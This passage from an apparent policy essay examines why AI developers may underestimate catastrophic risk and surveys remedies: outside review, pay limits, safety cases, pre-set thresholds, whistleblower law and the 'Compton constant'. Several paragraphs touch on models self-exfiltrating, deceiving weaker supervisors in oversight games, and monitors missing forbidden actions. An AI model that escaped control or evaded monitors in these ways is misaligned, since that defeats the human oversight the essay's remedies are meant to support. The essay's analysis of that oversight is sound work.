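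The most important exception is a developer whose estimates are well calibrated, meaning that when it puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in 1,000, one happens about once in 1,000 such cases. Its estimates already account for its errors, so raising them would count those errors twice. Nobody can yet check whether a developer's estimates are well calibrated for AI catastrophes.

The Castle bomb tests show the same effect in real data. Historians can compare the result with a first prediction for five of the six tests. The geometric mean of measured yield divided by predicted yield, which treats doubling and halving as equal and opposite, is 1.07, so by that measure the designers had almost no overall bias. But the ordinary average of the same ratios is 1.65, which means the explosions were on average 65% bigger than predicted.

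A factor of ten is not extreme. Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. His *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, or about 1 in 68, so the managers' figure was some 1,500 times too low.

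This correction only allows for errors. Reducing them takes different measures for different causes.

### Reviewers who did not build the system

If attachment biases a builder's risk estimate, someone else should redo it. Since circus creators judged other people's acts more accurately than managers did, the best reviewer may be someone who builds similar things but did not build this one. Los Alamos and Livermore, two American nuclear weapons laboratories, review each other's warhead assessments. Such reviews are harder to arrange for AI, because a reviewer from a rival company would have a commercial reason to find fault and would learn the developer's secrets.

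Reviewers can also become attached to the people they review. In *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity*, Bamber and Iyer (2007) surveyed practising auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more likely to give way to its preferred accounting. Auditors who had more experience or identified more with their profession were less likely to do so. The survey shows a link but doesn't establish a cause. An evaluator who spends months inside an AI company may likewise start to share its outlook without having built anything there.

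Replacing reviewers regularly could limit their attachment to the systems they review. American law requires the partner who leads a public company's audit to step aside after five years. But new reviewers know less about what they are reviewing, and *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud was more likely in the first three years of an audit firm's relationship with a client. It found no evidence that fraud became more likely after many years. Companies with something to hide may also change auditors more often, which would exaggerate the difference. An AI developer could stagger the terms of two outside teams so that one always knows the systems well.

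Independent review does little good if the reviewer doesn't know what has changed. The US aviation regulator delegated much of the approval of Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and key people at the regulator did not know that Boeing had made an automatic flight control much more powerful late in the design. That control contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

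### Limits on pay and shares

Strong evidence on conflict of interest comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. According to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013), the auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when 59% did.

The researchers then changed the system for a random group of plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and remeasured some of the emissions to check their reports. In the second year they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution.

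The experiment tested all these changes together, so we don't know which mattered most. If the repeat measurements mattered most, the result will apply poorly to AI catastrophes, because nobody can measure their true probability a week later. It should apply better to questions whose answers can be checked, such as how often a safety filter fails.

Limits on gifts and sales visits have had a smaller effect in medicine. Larkin and colleagues (2017) studied 19 American academic medical centres that restricted visits from drug company representatives. The promoted drugs' market share among the centres' doctors then fell by about 9%, compared with similar doctors elsewhere.

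Disclosing a conflict of interest is a poor substitute for removing it. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When they had to disclose this, they suggested even higher values, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough.

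An AI company could give the staff who sign its risk assessments fixed pay and a diversified investment fund instead of company shares. That might drive away some of its best safety researchers, since shares can be worth far more than a salary. It also wouldn't remove the bias that comes from taking a side, which persisted in the accounting experiments even when the experimenters paid participants for accuracy.

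### Hiring people who disagree

If a company attracts only people who already see little danger, asking more of them won't help much. The statistics of averages show why:

variance of the group's average error = variance of one person's error × [r + (1 − r) ÷ n]

Here n is the number of people and r is the correlation between their errors. If r is 0.8, averaging ten people's estimates removes only 18% of the variance. If r is 0.2, it removes 72%. A varied group of ten is therefore much more useful than a uniform group of a thousand.

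Medicine provides some evidence that a group's membership changes its verdict. Kahan and colleagues (1996) compared doctors' ratings of when various procedures were appropriate. Doctors who performed a procedure tended to rate it more favourably than other doctors did, though this does not show which group was right. There is little direct evidence that hiring a wider range of people improves safety judgments, and recruits may come to share their colleagues' views. Carol Cohn found that learning the nuclear strategists' language made her less afraid.

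A company could ask recruits for their risk estimates on their first day and again each year, to distinguish views they already held when they joined from changes caused by the work.

### Written safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The main claim might be that a model can't copy itself out of the company's computers, divided into smaller claims with evidence for each. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step instead of a general impression of safety.

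The argument may still be wrong. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) point out that a very low calculated risk is only as good as the calculation:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is)

Suppose a safety case estimates the risk at 1 in 1,000, but there is a 5% chance that it has a serious flaw and the true risk is 5%. The total risk is then 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00345, or about 1 in 290, and most of it comes from the possible flaw. The Castle Bravo prediction was wrong because of this kind of flaw, since the designers' model left out most of what lithium-7 would do.

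Safety cases can also fail because their writers already believe the conclusion. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems, the successor to the plane's manufacturer, had recently prepared a safety case that missed the danger. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open, but an independent adviser, QinetiQ, still signed off the work.

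Cost and familiarity with the aircraft explain the flawed safety case for the RAF's Nimrod at least as well as attachment does. In the Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter and "home-grown". He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", because people asked to prove safety tend to look for evidence of it. An AI company could go further and pay a second team to write the strongest argument that the model is unsafe.

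### Thresholds and forecasts fixed before testing

A builder who sees a test result before deciding what would be acceptable can find a reason to accept it. Medical researchers tried to prevent this by making scientists register what they would measure before a trial started. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined large American trials aimed at preventing or treating heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 after 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcomes.

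Registration probably explains part of that fall, although standard care had also improved, which makes a new treatment's benefit harder to show. Registration works only if someone compares the results with the plan. *COMPare* (Goldacre and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that 58 had left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so.

AI companies decide when to change the safety thresholds they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. It also reports that the companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and a clear statement of who decides. Some changes are sensible, because a threshold written in 2023 may measure the wrong thing. A company could apply a new threshold to future models,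 still judge the current model by the old one, and publish both results.

Forecasts would help to measure builders' bias directly. Before testing a model, its builders could write down how many unauthorised actions they expect in 10,000 trials and give the number to an outsider. After 20 forecasts, the ratios of actual to expected results would show which way the builders usually err and by how much. If they forecast these common failures badly, there is little reason to trust their estimates of rare disasters, which they might misjudge even if their forecasts were good.

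### Protected dissent

On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. A senior manager told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". The company reversed its advice, and the seven people aboard died the next day. At Livermore, Roy Woodruff's director similarly discouraged him from sending letters that corrected Edward Teller's claims about the X-ray laser.

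Insiders often find problems that official reviewers miss. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17% of them, and auditors exposed 10%. In 82% of the cases where the employee was named, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed as a result.

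California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, lets safety staff report catastrophic risks to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and forbids retaliation. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and update their board every quarter. But the law does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, whom AI companies often use for safety testing. The state fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that covered employees can also sue.

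Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An employee may find it hard to know whether a new kind of danger is that large. Employees can report a weak concern through the internal channel in good faith, but they may have no claim under the law if the company identifies and punishes them, because that protection requires reasonable cause.

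These protections help only people who notice a danger. Even perfect legal protection would have made no difference to Robert Wilson and Feynman at Los Alamos in May 1945, because by their own accounts they had stopped asking whether to continue.

### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton's supposed estimate of the risk that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he said it was not enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He argued that if several companies agreed on the number, their agreement would create the political will for global safety rules.

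Tegmark and three students proposed the term in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which studies how well a weaker AI can supervise a stronger one. They had AI models play simple games in which one side tried to deceive or defeat the other. When the stronger side led by 400 points on Elo, a rating system from chess, their estimates of how often supervision would succeed ranged from 9% in a war game to 52% in a debate where guessing would be right about half the time.

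The paper also shows why a single number isn't enough. If a company takes the same risk again and again, and one failure is permanent:

chance of still having control after n exposures = (1 − p)^n

If each exposure carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, the chance of avoiding harm altogether falls to a half after 693 exposures. With one exposure a week, that takes about 13 years. If the chance of harm is 1 in 200, it takes less than three years. A company can therefore reduce the total danger by taking the risk less often, even if it can't make each exposure safer.

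Compton's colleagues could at least calculate how fast hot air would gain and lose energy. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a superintelligent system would escape, and the researchers describe their games as simplified. For example, they prompted their models to deceive, which may differ from deception learned in training. Euronews (2025) reported that analysts who reviewed the institute's index found that no company had a testable plan for controlling highly capable systems. A company needs such a plan before anyone can calculate how likely it is to fail.

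A number can also look more certain than its source justifies. Tegmark's paper gives Compton's estimate as less than 3 in 100,000, which is 90 times the figure in The Guardian's article about the same paper. Tegmark's own estimate of the danger is 90%, and he campaigns for limits on AI, so a sceptic could suspect his assumptions as easily as a company's. Even if all the companies agreed on a figure, they might have made the same mistake.

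The proposal would be more useful if each company published the separate estimates behind its calculation, such as how often its monitors miss a forbidden action, how often a model tries one and how often staff respond too late. An outside team with the same information could make its own estimates before seeing the company's. Each estimate can be tested, and any consistent gap between the two sets would directly measure the builders' bias, the outsiders' bias or both.

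### What the current rules require

American rules for frontier developers now include some of these remedies. The White House accord is voluntary, and the three state laws are binding.

| Rule | Takes effect | Outside audit | Protection for dissent | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 | Yes, with no date for finishing | None among the dated commitments | None |
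| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | No | Yes | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Yes, from 2028 | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |

The accord's timetable is odd because the companies must hire the auditors a month before the deadline for putting minimum standards for their safety controls in place, which is the end of January, according to Stan. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so a firm could assess controls that it had helped to design. Her company sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does have this gap. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety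 Promises*.

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. Its main duties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), are to publish a safety framework, report on each new model before release, send the state assessments of catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. The RAISE Act has similar duties and a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days. But it has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

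The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) goes furthest. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars the developer from making payment depend on the audit's result. It also gives auditors access to unredacted documents and requires them to disclose their conflicts of interest.

These rules address financial interests much better than attachment. As in Gujarat before the experiment, the developer still chooses and pays its auditor. The law also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

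A bigger weakness is that a company could pass the audit even if its attachment led it to set its threshold too high. It would fail if it ignored the threshold, because the auditor checks whether the developer has met the law's requirements, including following its own framework, and whether its internal controls work. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. That is fair, since nobody should be fined for an honest mistake, but it means the ban will catch lies and miss most false statements that come from sincere bias.

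The public will see only a redacted audit report. DLA Piper (2026) notes that the developer must keep an unredacted copy, but no state body has an explicit right to it. Redactions have already hidden much of the evidence in METR's review of Anthropic. According to the firm, Congress is also considering independent audits in a draft federal bill.

Some developers may not be subject to the laws' strictest duties, which apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI identified only OpenAI as publicly known to meet both tests. For a company that just meets the revenue test, the maximum fine for a first violation would be 0.2% of annual revenue.

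None of the four rules limits the pay or shares of the employees who estimate risk, and none deals with whom a company hires.

### The case for keeping builders central

Builders usually know most about how a system could fail. The shuttle's engineers estimated its risk far better than their managers did, and Thiokol's engineers were right that cold weather made the launch dangerous. Anthropic's estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research was closer to METR's eventual figure than outside forecasts were. Excluding builders because they might be attached to their work would lose much of the best information about its risks.

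Qualified outsiders are also scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that traditional auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or enough independence. Many of those researchers have worked for the companies or would like to.

Outsiders have biases of their own. A regulator gets blamed for a disaster it allowed, but seldom for a useful product it delayed, so it has reason to exaggerate danger. An auditor wants its contract renewed, which gives it a reason to be lenient with the company that hired it. The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies while campaigning for limits on them, and one member of its 2026 grading panel, David Krueger, started a well-known public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Outsiders may still be right, but someone who discounts a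 developer's reassurance because of the developer's allegiance should be ready to discount a campaigner's warning for the same reason.

There is a stronger case for relying on builders to identify what could go wrong than to decide whether to go ahead. Thiokol's engineers gave the warning, but their managers, who wanted to satisfy a customer, decided how to respond. In large clinical trials, by contrast, the doctors running the trial usually don't see the combined results while it continues. An independent committee reviews them and can recommend stopping the trial if patients are being harmed. The doctors still design the treatment and report its side effects, because they know the patients best.
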